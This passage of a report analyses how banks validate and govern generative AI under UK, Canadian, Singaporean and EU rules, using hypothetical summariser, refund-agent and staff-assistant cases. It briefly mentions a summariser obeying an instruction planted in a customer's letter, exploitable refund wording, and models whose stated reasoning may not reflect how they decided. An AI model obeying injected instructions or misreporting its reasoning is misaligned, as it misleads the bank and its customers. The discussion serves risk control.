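Under the November 2025 draft, a bank's duties depended on whether AI was an integrated part of its business processes. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, discussed this test at length in its reply to MAS. For other AI, the draft seemed to require only basic policies. Waystone (2026), a compliance consultancy, put office copilots in this group and expected banks to set baseline policies for them, such as rules on permitted uses. At launch, the staff assistant might need little more than that.

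Once 40 loan officers rely on the assistant to check loan agreements, it has arguably become part of the lending process. The draft excluded summarising research papers but appears to have covered contract review tools, since ASIFMA asked MAS to lighten the obligations on them. The loan officers' task is much closer to contract review. The bank would then have to assess the risk of this use and apply suitable controls, including testing. This approach suits an invented use because the bank's duties grow as its staff come to depend on the tool.

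The bank still has to notice that its staff have come to depend on the assistant. MAS proposed that firms set up processes and systems to identify AI use consistently across their business areas. ASIFMA asked whether MAS meant automated discovery tools, manual attestations, or both. An automated search for AI software would find the staff assistant, which the bank already knows about, but not the task the loan officers use it for. The bank would have to ask the officers or read their requests to find that.

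ASIFMA also objected that the draft used "use case", "model" and "system" interchangeably. The distinction hardly matters for the summariser, which has a single use, but it determines whether the staff assistant needs one inventory entry or hundreds. ASIFMA could not tell whether the excluded uses still had to go in the inventory, and argued that requiring a full record of every use would discourage firms from adopting AI. It proposed a short record for low-risk uses and a full one for the others. An industry handbook published with MAS in March 2026 favours the use case as the unit. According to Linklaters, the handbook's recommendations include a risk assessment for each use case, proportionate controls, and reviews before and after deployment.

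MAS proposed to grade AI by its impact, its complexity and the bank's reliance on it. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, the assessment should consider the risk before and after controls. Most ASIFMA members wanted complexity to count for less, because a simple model can seriously affect clients while a complex internal tool may do little harm. The staff assistant partly supports their view. It is equally complex whether it is writing a birthday message or checking loan conditions, so a complexity rating can't distinguish its harmless uses from its dangerous ones. But complexity makes the assistant's performance on untested tasks harder to predict, so it still deserves some weight.

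The draft also called for tests that reflect the "full range of real-world conditions", a phrase ASIFMA wanted MAS to define more tightly. A large sample of last year's complaints comes close to that range for the summariser, but nobody knows what the full range is for the staff assistant. A validator could test the tasks that staff have reported and state that the result does not extend to other tasks.

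The bank is still responsible for the assistant if a vendor supplies it. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions will answer for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop or operate. ASIFMA had asked MAS to concentrate on AI that firms procure themselves, which would still have included the assistant. It also warned that vendors often change their products without notice. In the draft, MAS expected the bank to run its own tests to compensate when a vendor discloses too little. More material AI would need review by independent parties, and ASIFMA asked MAS to confirm that a separate team inside the bank would qualify.

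### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on developers of general-purpose models regardless of how customers use them, and sets separate duties for the systems that firms build with those models. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce any systemic risks. These duties give a bank better information about the vendor's model, but they do not require the developer to test it on the bank's loan agreements.

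The AI Act's most demanding duties for AI systems depend on a system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is usually the firm that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and a firm that uses the system in its work is a deployer. Under the Act, the vendor normally writes the statement of intended use, at least at first, whereas in model validation the bank writes it.

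The EU AI Act treats some systems as high-risk because of their purpose. These include systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (individuals), with an exemption for those that detect financial fraud. Euronews (2025) describes this use more broadly as the assessment of loan applications. A scorecard for companies would generally fall outside the Act's category, although one that scores sole traders might not.

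Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems. Suppose the vendor sells the staff assistant for drafting and searching documents. The consumer lending team in Frankfurt then writes a standard prompt that takes an applicant's payslips and bank statements and returns an opinion on whether the person will repay. Managers approve it, and 60 loan officers start using it. The bank has now given the assistant a high-risk purpose that the vendor did not, and so has become its provider.

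Once the high-risk rules apply, the bank as provider would have to manage the system's risks, document how it works, design human oversight, and assess whether it complies with the Act. For credit assessment, the bank can assess compliance itself, without an outside body. The vendor generally has to supply information and reasonable technical help, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Such an exclusion in the vendor's terms could therefore leave the bank responsible for a system that it did not build and can't fully document.

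The outcome is less clear when a single loan officer types the same request without permission. The Act refers to a change in the system's intended purpose, and the bank could argue that one employee's breach of its rules doesn't change the purpose of a system used by thousands. That argument would be weaker if the bank knew about the practice and let it continue.

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, including those for credit assessment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. High-risk AI embedded in products under EU safety law has until 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly.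 An assistant may soon lose that exemption if its vendor replaces the underlying model every few months.

The loan officers who compare company accounts with loan agreements would probably not trigger any of this, because they are checking whether a company has kept its promises, not assessing an individual's creditworthiness. A missed breach might cost the bank $10 million, but the Act does not classify uses by the bank's losses. The Act also doesn't generally require a bank to keep an inventory of ordinary AI tools, but a bank that doesn't track what staff do with the assistant can't tell whether it has become a provider.

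### Who is responsible for unlisted uses

The table applies each text to the staff assistant. The Singapore entries on inventories and uses draw on the 2025 draft.

| | UK | Canada | Singapore | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and dates | SS1/23, in effect since 17 May 2024 | E-23, from 1 May 2027 | AI guidelines, from 7 October 2027, with the rest by 7 October 2028 | AI Act, with credit assessment duties from 2 December 2027 |
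| Is it in the inventory? | Probably | Yes, unless its risk is negligible | Probably, once part of a business process; unclear before that | No general duty |
| Must the bank list its uses? | Intended use, compared with actual use | Yes, but the level of detail is up to the bank | Material uses; rules on permitted uses may be enough for the rest | No, but it must recognise high-risk ones |
| Who validates it? | The bank's independent validators | A reviewer independent of the developers | Independent parties, for material uses | The provider, if the use is high-risk |
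| What if staff invent a use? | Validate it or approve an exception | Review it in proportion to risk | Add controls as the bank comes to depend on it | The bank may become the provider if the use is high-risk |

None of the four texts solves the problem of unlisted uses. In the UK, Canada and Singapore, supervisors make the bank responsible for them, and the EU does so when the new use is high-risk. Singapore comes closest, because MAS proposed that banks look for AI use and strengthen their controls as they rely on it more. The EU attaches the heaviest consequences to a change of purpose, but only when the new purpose is one that its lawmakers listed in advance.

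Even a bank that learned of every new use could not validate them all. Suppose one in 200 of its 40,000 employees finds a new recurring use for the assistant each month, which makes 200 new uses a month. One employee can keep the list up to date if each use takes half an hour to record, but the bank needs about 150 full-time validators if each takes 15 working days to validate.

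## Deciding what to validate and stating its use

A bank that can't validate 200 new uses a month has to choose what to validate instead. It could validate the foundation model itself, or the platform, meaning the bank's own installation of the model, with its logins, filters, document search and request logs. It could also keep validating every use and accept the cost, or validate the platform once and give most uses a lighter check.

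### Four possible units of validation

Suppose the bank runs 200 uses on one platform, and a full validation of each takes 15 working days. Six of those days cover matters common to all the uses, such as the vendor's documents and the handling of customer data, and nine cover the use itself. Validating the foundation model alone takes 40 days, and validating the whole platform takes 60.

| What the bank validates | What this covers | What it misses | Days for 200 uses |
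|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation model | General abilities and faults, such as inventing facts | Everything the bank adds, and whether an answer is good enough for a given job | 40 |
| The shared platform | Filters, logins, document search, request logs | Whether an answer is good enough for a given job | 60 |
| Each use | Model, instructions and task together | Faults that hit many uses at once | 3,000 |
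| The platform once, then 10 uses in depth and 190 lightly | The shared parts and the riskiest uses | Errors that a two-day check can't find | 530 |

Validating only the foundation model takes little work, but it is weak evidence of how well the model will do any particular job. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, attribute this to how developers train these models. Developers train a task-specific system towards a known goal, so an evaluator has an obvious target, a limited range of inputs and reproducible results. With a general-purpose model, evaluators instead test broad abilities such as reasoning, typically with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues call the link between these abilities and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous".

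They also argue that some harms appear only when an evaluator looks at the model and its application together. For example, the vendor's model might summarise letters well, but the bank's developers have told it to keep every summary under 80 words, so it drops the allegation of fraud in a long letter. Testing the model alone wouldn't reveal this, and the vendor doesn't know about the limit.

A platform test can show that the filter removes card numbers or that the logs record every request, and those results hold for all 200 uses. Whether a summary is complete depends on the task, so a platform test can't establish it.

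Validating each use is closest to what the bank does with its scorecard. Results also transfer poorly from one use to another. According to Wang and colleagues, different instructions or extra training can make the same model behave very differently, even on tasks that seem similar. So a good result for the complaint summariser is weak evidence about a second summariser that the mortgage department built with its own instructions.

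The combined approach saves time in two ways. Validating the common parts once, instead of repeating six days of work for each of 200 uses, reduces the total from 3,000 days to 1,860 without losing evidence. Spending two days instead of nine on 190 of the uses saves another 1,330 days, but does lose evidence. If 200 more uses arrive the next month, validating them takes 470 days, or about 24 full-time validators instead of 150. A large bank could afford that, but the result depends on picking the right ten uses for the longer examination.

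The bank also needs a rule for what counts as one use, or a project team could describe 12 tasks as one to get them approved faster. One workable rule is to group two tasks if the same test sample and the same list of serious errors would work for both. Writing birthday messages and writing farewell messages can count as one use. Checking a manufacturer's accounts against a debt limit is a separate use from checking a property developer's loan against the value of its buildings, because a sample of manufacturers would not test how the assistant handles valuations.

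### What the Wells Fargo authors propose

Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, treat each use as the unit to validate. All seven authors worked at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, but they present the views as their own, not necessarily the bank's. They designed their framework to fit the 2011 guidance and believe it is the first to set out the extra tests that generative AI needs under each part of validation.

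The process begins when somebody identifies a use case. Several independent groups assess its risks, and the bank gives the use case a rating that sets the minimum checks. Developers choose a foundation model and test it, then validators challenge their work and run their own tests. Before launch, staff confirm that the outputs are as expected and that the required controls are in place. Even when validators review the foundation model, they judge its risks for the target use.

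Bhattacharyya and colleagues list "usage risk" among the risks that generative AI increases, because people can use an off-the-shelf foundation model for purposes the bank has not approved. The 2011 guidance warned about the same misuse.

The authors name three kinds of application, and suggest quality measures for two of them.

| Application | Example in a bank | Measures suggested for this task |
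|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Finding out from call transcripts what troubles customers | Does the summary capture every key point, avoid misrepresenting facts and read well? |
| Answering from documents | Summarising outside research for a credit memo | Do the retrieved passages support the answer, does it fit the question, and are they the right passages? |
| Open-ended drafting | First drafts of internal messages, marketing, or legal and policy documents | None |

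In the first two applications, a validator can compare the output with a source text. A request to draft a policy on working from home comes with no such text. The authors recommend testing generative models for invented facts and offensive language. The draft could pass both tests and still be a bad policy, for instance because it lets staff take customer files home.

The paper suggests locking a tool to one approved task as an example of a control on usage. This would suit the summariser. For a drafting tool, the bank would still have to define that task, since "first drafts of internal documents" covers both a lunch invitation and the bank's rules on money laundering.

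### A use statement for each case

The OCC tells its examiners that managing AI risk starts with a "clearly defined and documented" purpose. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may record what a system is and is not designed to do, who or what may invoke it, which data and systems it may access, what actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. The bank may do this before deployment and again after a material change. The table applies these headings to the three cases, with two versions for the staff assistant.

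| | Complaint summariser | Refund agent | Staff assistant (narrow) | Staff assistant (broad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to | Summarise each complaint in up to 150 words for the employee handling it | Decide requests for refunds of fees up to $100 under the refund policy | Draft, translate and summarise text; search internal documents | Help employees with office work |
| Not designed to | Judge the complaint or answer the customer | Refund interest or disputed card payments | Support decisions on credit, prices, accounts or customers | Do anything unlawful or against bank policy |
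| Who or what may invoke it | The complaints system, once per complaint | Customers who have logged in | All 40,000 employees | All 40,000 employees |
| Data and systems | The complaint | The customer's own account; the refund policy | Internal documents without customer data | Anything the employee may already open |
| Actions | Save a summary in the complaint file | Look up fees, ask questions, pay a refund into the same account | Display text | Display text |
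| Review or suspension | Suspend if more than 1 in 100 checked summaries omits an allegation of fraud | Send a customer's third request in a year to staff; suspend if refunds pass $25,000 in a day | Suspend if employees use it for excluded decisions | Suspend if it shows a document to someone who may not see it |

The statements for the summariser and the refund agent each give a validator a population to sample, an error to count and a threshold, as the scorecard's statement did. Customers request about $13,000 of refunds on an average day, so if the agent pays out $25,000 in a day, something has probably gone wrong. Because of the words "who or what", the bank also has to decide whether a customer's own AI agent logging in and asking for a refund counts as the customer asking, which is a question a scorecard's owner never faced.

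The narrow statement of use rules out much of what makes the assistant worth buying. Suppose 45 percent of its 2 million monthly requests have some bearing on an excluded decision, and each one saves an employee five minutes. The bank would lose 75,000 hours of saved time a month, roughly the working time of 500 people. Many employees would probably ignore the rule, and the suspension clause would not stop them. The 40 loan officers who compare accounts with loan agreements would be enough to trigger the clause, but no executive would take the assistant away from the other 39,960 employees because of 40 people.

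The broad statement permits the loan officers' task and nearly everything else. Its suspension clause covers confidentiality but sets no error rate, because no single kind of mistake is common to all office work. A validator could confirm that the assistant respects access rights, but couldn't judge whether its answers are good enough.

A bank can reduce the problem by setting three levels of permission in the statement. Employees may use the assistant freely for work that no decision about money, customers or the law depends on. They may also use it for tasks on a list that validators have tested, such as checking a manufacturer's accounts against a debt limit. Anything else needs approval first. The loan officers could then seek approval for their task, and the list would grow as staff proposed new entries. Similarly, the Federal Reserve and OCC recommend that a bank extending a model beyond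 its original application consider further analysis of the new use and review the existing controls. Unless the bank adds technical limits, this approach still relies on employees to notice when a decision depends on the assistant's output.

### Whether a defined use gives a standard of correctness

A precise statement of a system's use would be of little help if nobody could say what a correct output looks like. Relins and Birks (2026) make this argument about policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* and extend it to other public services. They say that the developers of a narrow tool settle what counts as correct when they define the task. A facial recognition system, for example, is correct when it matches the right two images.

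Text has no equivalent, because a writer can express the same fact in many acceptable ways. A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence, if it reasons badly from true facts or leaves out the most important evidence. Relins and Birks call this a problem of construct validity, meaning that nobody has defined precisely enough what is to be measured. They conclude that accuracy "cannot be quantified over unbounded outputs".

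They anticipate the reply that a bank or police force can build a narrow tool on top of the general model. In their view, the distinction between narrow and general-purpose AI "must follow the model, not the wrapper", so the complaint summariser is general-purpose however narrow its task looks. They would treat a whole chain as general-purpose if a general-purpose model performs even one step, such as extracting figures for a scorecard.

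A vendor can't define what counts as a correct output because it sells the same model to banks, schools and game studios. The bank knows why it wants complaints summarised, so it can write down that a good summary names the product, the amount in dispute, what the customer wants, and any allegation of fraud or discrimination. Two experienced employees can then grade the same 100 summaries without seeing each other's marks. If they agree on 95, the bank has a usable standard, but if they agree on only 60, it has to rewrite the list or accept that it doesn't know what it wants from a summary.

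The same exercise shows which of the assistant's tasks have a standard to grade against. A loan agreement may cap a company's debt at three times its earnings, and if the accounts show 3.2 times, an answer that reports no breach is wrong. Graders would agree on nearly all such cases. They would agree much less about a strategy paper, even one written by a colleague, because the task itself lacks a standard.

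Relins and Birks partly concede the point in their recommendations. They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed evaluation methods for specific policing tasks, and they call this "a concrete and achievable standard". If researchers can develop such a method for a policing task, a bank can develop one for complaints. The remaining dispute is whether the bank should have the method before launch. It can have one for the summariser by then, because it already has last year's complaints on file.

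Their argument is stronger on two other points. The first is that passing a test doesn't make an output fit for use. They cite an experiment by Rein (2025), who gave general-purpose models programming tasks that software could mark automatically, and found that code that passed was often unfit for use. A summary could contain every item on the bank's list but put the allegation of fraud in the last line, where a hurried employee won't read it. The list needs an item about emphasis, and the bank may only learn this after mishandling a complaint.

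The other is that a fixed task doesn't limit how the model can fail. A scorecard given bad data returns a bad score, but the summariser might invent a phone call, describe one customer as "aggressive" and another as "distressed" for the same behaviour, or follow an instruction in the letter to report the matter as resolved. The wrapper provides a definition of success but can't provide a complete list of failures, so the validator has to look for some that aren't in the statement.

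These differences are a reason to check whether a simpler tool would do. Relins and Birks prefer a narrow tool wherever one is viable. Bhattacharyya and colleagues want validators to compare a generative summariser with an extractive one, which copies sentences from the original instead of writing new ones. An extractive summariser can't invent a phone call, although it can leave out the fraud. If it does nearly as well on the bank's 1,000 test complaints, the bank has little reason to accept the generative one's additional ways of failing.

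### Grading the uses

The risk tier determines which ten uses get nine days of a validator's time and which 190 get two. The 2026 guidance doesn't cover generative AI, but a bank can borrow its method, in which a model's materiality depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output influences the bank's decisions, which the bank might measure by the size of the portfolio concerned. Purpose matters because the agencies generally regard models as riskier if a bank uses them to meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. The agencies consider complexity and input quality separately, as part of a model's inherent risk.

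The OCC examiner framework suggests that a bank may grade AI by the potential consequences of a failure, the transfer of agency (how far the system decides and acts in place of a person) and the degree of human oversight. Other factors that Morrison Foerster lists include whether the bank can reverse a mistake, how sensitive the data is, and how much the system is permitted to do. The table grades the three cases by both methods, with separate grades for two uses of the staff assistant.

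| | Exposure and purpose | Consequence, agency and oversight | Suggested tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint summariser | Medium: 20,000 complaints a month, some alleging fraud | Medium: a missed allegation matters, but an employee handles each complaint | Medium |
| Staff assistant, birthday messages | Low | Low | Low |
| Staff assistant, loan agreements | High: large loans, and the purpose is to manage credit risk | High: a missed breach is costly, and the officer may not reread the accounts | High |
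| Refund agent | Low: $400,000 of requests a month, for customer service | Medium: small sums, but no person approves a payment | Medium while the payment limits hold |

The two methods disagree about the refund agent. If it wrongly paid 5 percent of the money requested, the bank would lose $20,000 a month, a trivial amount for a bank of this size. Judged by exposure and purpose, the agent belongs in the same tier as the birthday messages. The OCC's factors raise its grade because it decides and pays by itself. The bank can often take back a mistaken refund, but it may never hear from a customer whom the agent wrongly refused. The agent's tier also depends on the limits in the use statement. Without the $100 cap and the daily threshold, anyone who found wording that always produced a refund could reuse it all night, and the agent would belong in the top tier.

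No single grade fits the assistant. If loan officers use it for 20 checks a month on loans that average $10 million, it influences $200 million of lending, 500 times the sum that customers ask the refund agent for. Yet those 20 checks are only one in 100,000 of the assistant's requests. The assistant matches the OCC's example of a lower-risk drafting tool only while employees use it just for drafting. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also consider how feasible it is to implement the controls a model needs. This counts against the assistant as a whole, because limiting one refund is much easier than limiting everything 40,000 people might ask.

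Grading by consequence is still better than grading by technology. Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators focus on what a system does and its consequences, since rules about a technique encourage firms to change the technique. Their example is EU legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted one method of altering DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which can carry comparable or greater risks. If a bank graded its AI by sophistication, a project team could get a lower tier by replacing the refund agent's foundation model with fixed rules, even though the tool would pay out the same money.

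Any grade can become wrong when someone reuses an output for another purpose. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident summary that seems like a clerical convenience until a supervisor uses it to decide whether a vulnerable person needs protection. In the bank, an analyst might ask the assistant for two paragraphs on a borrower's annual report to prepare for a meeting, and three weeks later a colleague might paste them into the memo for a $10 million loan. Neither employee meant to break the rules, and the original request deserved its low tier when the analyst made it. The agencies advise banks to watch for conditions that would make an immaterial model material, but this assumes that the bank can see where the output goes.

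The bank can at least check its own grading. If 10 of the 190 lightly checked uses belong in a higher tier, and validators examine 20 random ones in depth each month, they have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the ten. This takes an extra 140 working days a month, or seven validators. The random checks would also discourage project managers from understating what their tools are for.

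### When 200 uses share one model

Use-by-use grading treats each failure as a separate event. Suppose each of the 200 uses has a 2 percent chance of a serious fault in any month. If the faults are independent, the bank can expect about four a month and will very rarely see more than ten. A team of validators and developers can handle that many.

Now suppose that half of each use's risk comes from the shared model. In one month out of 100, or roughly once every eight years, a vendor's update breaks all 200 uses. In other months, each use has about a 1 percent chance of failing by itself. The average is still four faults a month, but the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical month is from the average, rises from about 2 to about 20. If each fault costs $50,000 to fix, a normal month costs $100,000 and a month with a bad update costs $10 million. The forms that describe the 200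 uses would look the same in either case, since each use has the same 2 percent risk.

A fallback plan can depend on the same model as the system it replaces. The summariser's owner may have written that employees will paste complaints into the staff assistant during an outage, but the assistant runs on the same model.

A shared fault can also be too slight to notice in a single use. Relins and Birks warn that many low-stakes uses may together affect an organisation more than one high-stakes system. If an update makes the model slightly less likely to report bad news, each summary and draft may still be acceptable. But over a year the bank's managers would read thousands of documents with the same bias, and they could not detect it by comparing one document with another.

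Relying too heavily on ratings has already proved expensive in finance. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) recalls that, in the early 2000s, investors and regulators treated all debt with the top AAA rating as low-risk, including both ordinary corporate bonds and the safest slices of pools of riskier mortgage-related securities. The centre calls this error "under-classification", which means putting different things in one category. A bank makes a similar mistake if its low tier doesn't distinguish a tool that fails alone from one that would fail along with 199 others.

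Supervisors give banks somewhat different guidance on assessing risk across models. In the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC still recommend assessing risk in aggregate as well as model by model. In its examiner framework, the OCC lists dependence on other systems as a factor in grading a use and suggests that internal reports may cover concentrations, but it also states that the framework implies no requirement to aggregate AI risk. An examiner could ask about a model shared by several uses, and a bank that had graded each use only individually could reply that it was not required to do more.

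It would be better to give the foundation model and the platform their own inventory entry that lists every use depending on them. The entry's tier should be at least as high as that of the riskiest use, and higher if many uses would stop together. In this bank, the platform would be in the top tier even if it supported only 200 low-tier uses. This also changes the case for the combined approach, since validating the platform once both saves six days per use and makes somebody responsible for faults that no owner of a single use would look for, including faults in a model the bank did not build.

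## Judging the design of a vendor's model

Once the foundation model has its own inventory entry, a validator has to review its conceptual soundness, which means judging how its developers built it and whether there is good reason to expect it to work. Good past results aren't enough to show this. If a scorecard gave extra points to firms whose names began with A, and those firms happened to repay well last year, the outcomes would look fine. A validator would still object, because nobody could explain why the pattern should hold next year.

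The scorecard's developers work for the bank and can answer questions about its design, assumptions and data, but the vendor of a foundation model usually keeps its training data, code and methods to itself.

| Question | Scorecard | Foundation model behind the complaint summariser | What the validator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory: why should it work? | Firms that resemble past defaulters default more often | Learning to predict the next piece of text, over a vast amount of text, produces a general skill with language | An answer, but too general to show that summaries will be complete |
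| Variables: what affects the output? | Ten facts about the firm | Every word of the bank's instructions and the customer's letter | An answer about what goes in, and a substitute for how much each part counts |
| Data: what did it learn from? | 25,000 past loans | Text that the vendor chose and does not disclose in detail | No answer |
| Assumptions: what has to stay true? | Next year's applicants resemble last year's | The bank's own assumptions, plus whatever the vendor rewarded in training | An answer for the bank's part, none for the vendor's |
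| Development tests: what did the builders find? | All the results, including failures | The results the vendor chose to release | A substitute |
| Reasons: why this output? | Add up the points | Billions of calculations | A weak substitute |

The missing data causes the most trouble. The scorecard's validator could compare the old loans with today's applications and confirm that race was not on the card. The foundation model's validator can do neither, and also can't tell whether the vendor trained the model on the questions in a public test. If so, a high score may only show that the model memorized the answers.

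The bank can work around parts of this. Its complaint letters are private, so the vendor probably didn't train on them. The validator can also take 200 letters, change only the customer's name to one more common in another ethnic group, and see whether the summaries change in tone. But this test can detect only a bias the validator thought to look for.

### How much ignorance supervisors accept

Banks bought models whose workings vendors kept secret long before they bought AI. In the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC acknowledge that a vendor may withhold code, data and methodology, but they say the principles of model risk management still apply. They recommend that a bank understand a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, and keep checking that it remains accurate and fit for purpose. The bank's own staff or an outside party may do the validation.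 The guidance does not formally cover generative AI, and a bank that applied these recommendations to a generative AI summariser would be unable to meet the one on development data.

Supervisors differ on what a bank should do when it does not fully understand a vendor's model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, compared model risk rules in five countries. The 2011 US guidance let banks rely more heavily on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how the output moves). Japan's supervisor accepts that validation may have to use the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter and considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it.

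A strict reading of the Emirati rule would forbid all three of the hypothetical bank's AI systems, and many others. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it relied on third-party models. The rule is clear, but it makes no distinction between a summariser whose work an employee can check against the letter and an agent that pays out money unsupervised. The US and Japanese approach is more practical if the substitutes are good enough.

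### What a vendor's documents can establish

Developers of leading models often publish a system card, a document that reports how they tested a model, what it does badly and which safeguards they added. A validator can use it to identify the version the bank is buying, see which languages and tasks the developer tested, and list known faults for the bank to test. The developer chooses which results to include, and the card can't show that the model summarises the bank's complaints well, because the developer has never seen them.

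When staff invent a new use for a model, the weaknesses reported in its system card are more useful than the strengths. If the developer reports that the model often misreads figures in scanned tables, loan officers who use the staff assistant to compare accounts with loan agreements have a reason to stop giving it scanned accounts, even though the developer did not have their use in mind. A high score for reading tables would not justify relying on the assistant for this work, because the accounts may have footnotes, foreign currencies or restated figures that the test lacked.

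The bank can also ask the vendor for information it has not published. McKenzie (2026), in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, argues that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making systems they did not design and have no real insight into, and that they need to ask vendors hard questions. The bank might ask whether the product adds hidden instructions to each request, which tests the vendor ran but left out of the card, and how much notice the vendor gives before changing the model. In the EU, the code of practice for developers includes a standard documentation form, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think eases the problem somewhat.

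### What a comparison between vendors shows

The Federal Reserve and OCC suggest that for some models, benchmarking against other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory. A bank without access to the inner workings of vendors' models can still compare how several of them respond to the same questions.

Suppose an independent tester asks two vendors' models the same hard questions. Among the questions each model doesn't answer correctly, the tester counts how often the model guesses instead of answering "I don't know." The first model guesses on 60 percent of these questions and the second on 10 percent.

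Without the comparison, a bank might have considered the two products interchangeable, or chosen the first because it did better on tests of general ability. The comparison also gives the validator a reason to check whether the summariser makes up an amount when a customer's letter does not mention one.

A bank can't calculate from the rate how many wrong answers it would get, because the rate leaves out the questions that a model answers correctly. If the first model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, it gives 12 wrong answers and declines 8. If the second answers 40 correctly, it gives 6 wrong answers and declines 54. The second model is safer for deciding refunds, if staff can take over the cases it declines. But loan officers would probably stop using an assistant that declined more than half their questions.

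A bank's task may also differ from the test. The summariser is given the letter, so it doesn't need to recall facts about the world. A tester might also let each model do as much computation as it can before answering, while a bank paying for 2 million requests a month might choose a cheaper setting. The bank's instructions could raise or lower the rate.

If loan officers use the assistant for a task nobody has listed, such as finding debt limits in loan agreements, a low rate gives the bank some reason to hope that the assistant will report when it can't find one. To know, a validator would have to delete the limit from a set of real agreements and count how often the assistant supplies one anyway. Nobody will run that test before learning that loan officers use the assistant this way.

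### Reading the instructions and the documents

The bank itself writes the standing instructions that go to the model with every request, and the rules the software follows to retrieve documents for the model. A validator can read these line by line, as with a scorecard. The agencies recommend that banks document, justify and evaluate any customisation of a vendor's model. A paragraph of instructions may alter the output as much as a new variable would alter a scorecard's, so it deserves the same treatment.

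Retrieval errors are easy to overlook because the model may handle the wrong document correctly. Suppose a loan agreement caps a company's debt at three times its earnings, and a later amendment raises the cap to 3.5. The bank keeps amendments in a separate folder that the assistant doesn't search. If the company's debt is 3.2 times its earnings, the assistant wrongly reports a breach, even though it quotes the original clause accurately and gets the arithmetic right. A system card or vendor comparison would not have revealed the problem, but a validator could have found it in an afternoon by asking where the bank files its amendments.

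This review covers nearly everything the bank adds to the summariser and the refund agent. For the staff assistant, it covers the shared instructions and the document search, but employees write the rest of each prompt. The validator can still establish some facts that hold for every use, such as whether the search excludes expired policies or can reach amendments. If the bank told its staff that the search can't reach amendments, that would warn anyone who later wanted to use the assistant to check loan agreements.

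### Why explanation methods fit text poorly

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish interpretability from explainability, which people often confuse. A model is interpretable if a human can understand its inner workings, as with a small decision tree. It is explainable if someone can give the reasons for its output, even when the inner workings are too complex to follow. Banks that use machine learning for credit decisions get these reasons from methods that analyse the model from outside.

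SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides a model's output among its inputs. Suppose a model gives a typical firm a 4 percent chance of default and a particular firm 10 percent. Unlike the typical firm, this one has missed payments and is young. With the missed payments alone, the model would give 7 percent, and with youth alone, 5 percent. The missed payments therefore add 3 points if they come first (from 4 to 7) and 5 points if they come second (from 5 to 10), for an average of 4. Youth adds 1 point if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, for an average of 2. The two averages add up to the whole gap of 6 points.

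Another method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), makes slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, runs the model on them and fits a simpler model to the results. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. For example, the bank would have approved the mortgage if the applicant had owed 15 percent less.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list weaknesses that these explanation methods have even on tables of numbers. An explanation may not match what the model did, and it may not hold for a wider population. A small change in the data can produce a very different explanation. There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete, and a misleading one can look plausible.

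Text creates further problems for SHAP. The method divides a number among the model's inputs, but a summary is not a number. It also has to leave inputs out, which makes sense for a field such as time in business but not for a word, because removing "not" from "I did not authorise this payment" reverses its meaning. Ten inputs require 1,024 runs of the model, but a 400-word letter would require more than 10^120, so any practical method has to sample a tiny fraction of the combinations. The summary may also change when the letter hasn't, because the model picks its words partly at random. The summariser's worst mistake is to omit something, which leaves SHAP no words to explain.

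A validator can learn more by measuring how the model's output changes when relevant information is removed from the input. For example, the validator can run the summariser 20 times on a letter that alleges fraud, then 20 more times with the allegation deleted. If 19 of the first 20 summaries mention fraud and none of the second 20 do, the summariser is probably responding to the allegation. If 6 still mention fraud after the deletion, something else in the letter or the bank's instructions is causing it, and the summariser may report fraud that no customer alleged. The validator can design this test because fraud is known to matter in a complaint, but for a task that an employee invented last week, nobody has yet decided which information should matter.

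Asking the model for its reasons is easier but less reliable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that the reasoning steps a language model writes out may not reflect how it reached its conclusion. They also mention attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used to partially trace the intermediate steps inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Such tracing requires access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a closed model doesn't have.

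A stated reason can still be useful if somebody can check it. When the refund agent turns a customer down, it can cite a clause of the refund policy, and an employee can check whether that clause fits the case. The clause may not be what caused the refusal, but citing it lets the bank catch a wrong refusal. Likewise, if an assistant reports a breach and gives the page and figure behind it, the loan officer can verify the breach in a minute.

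### The Financial Stability Institute's proposals

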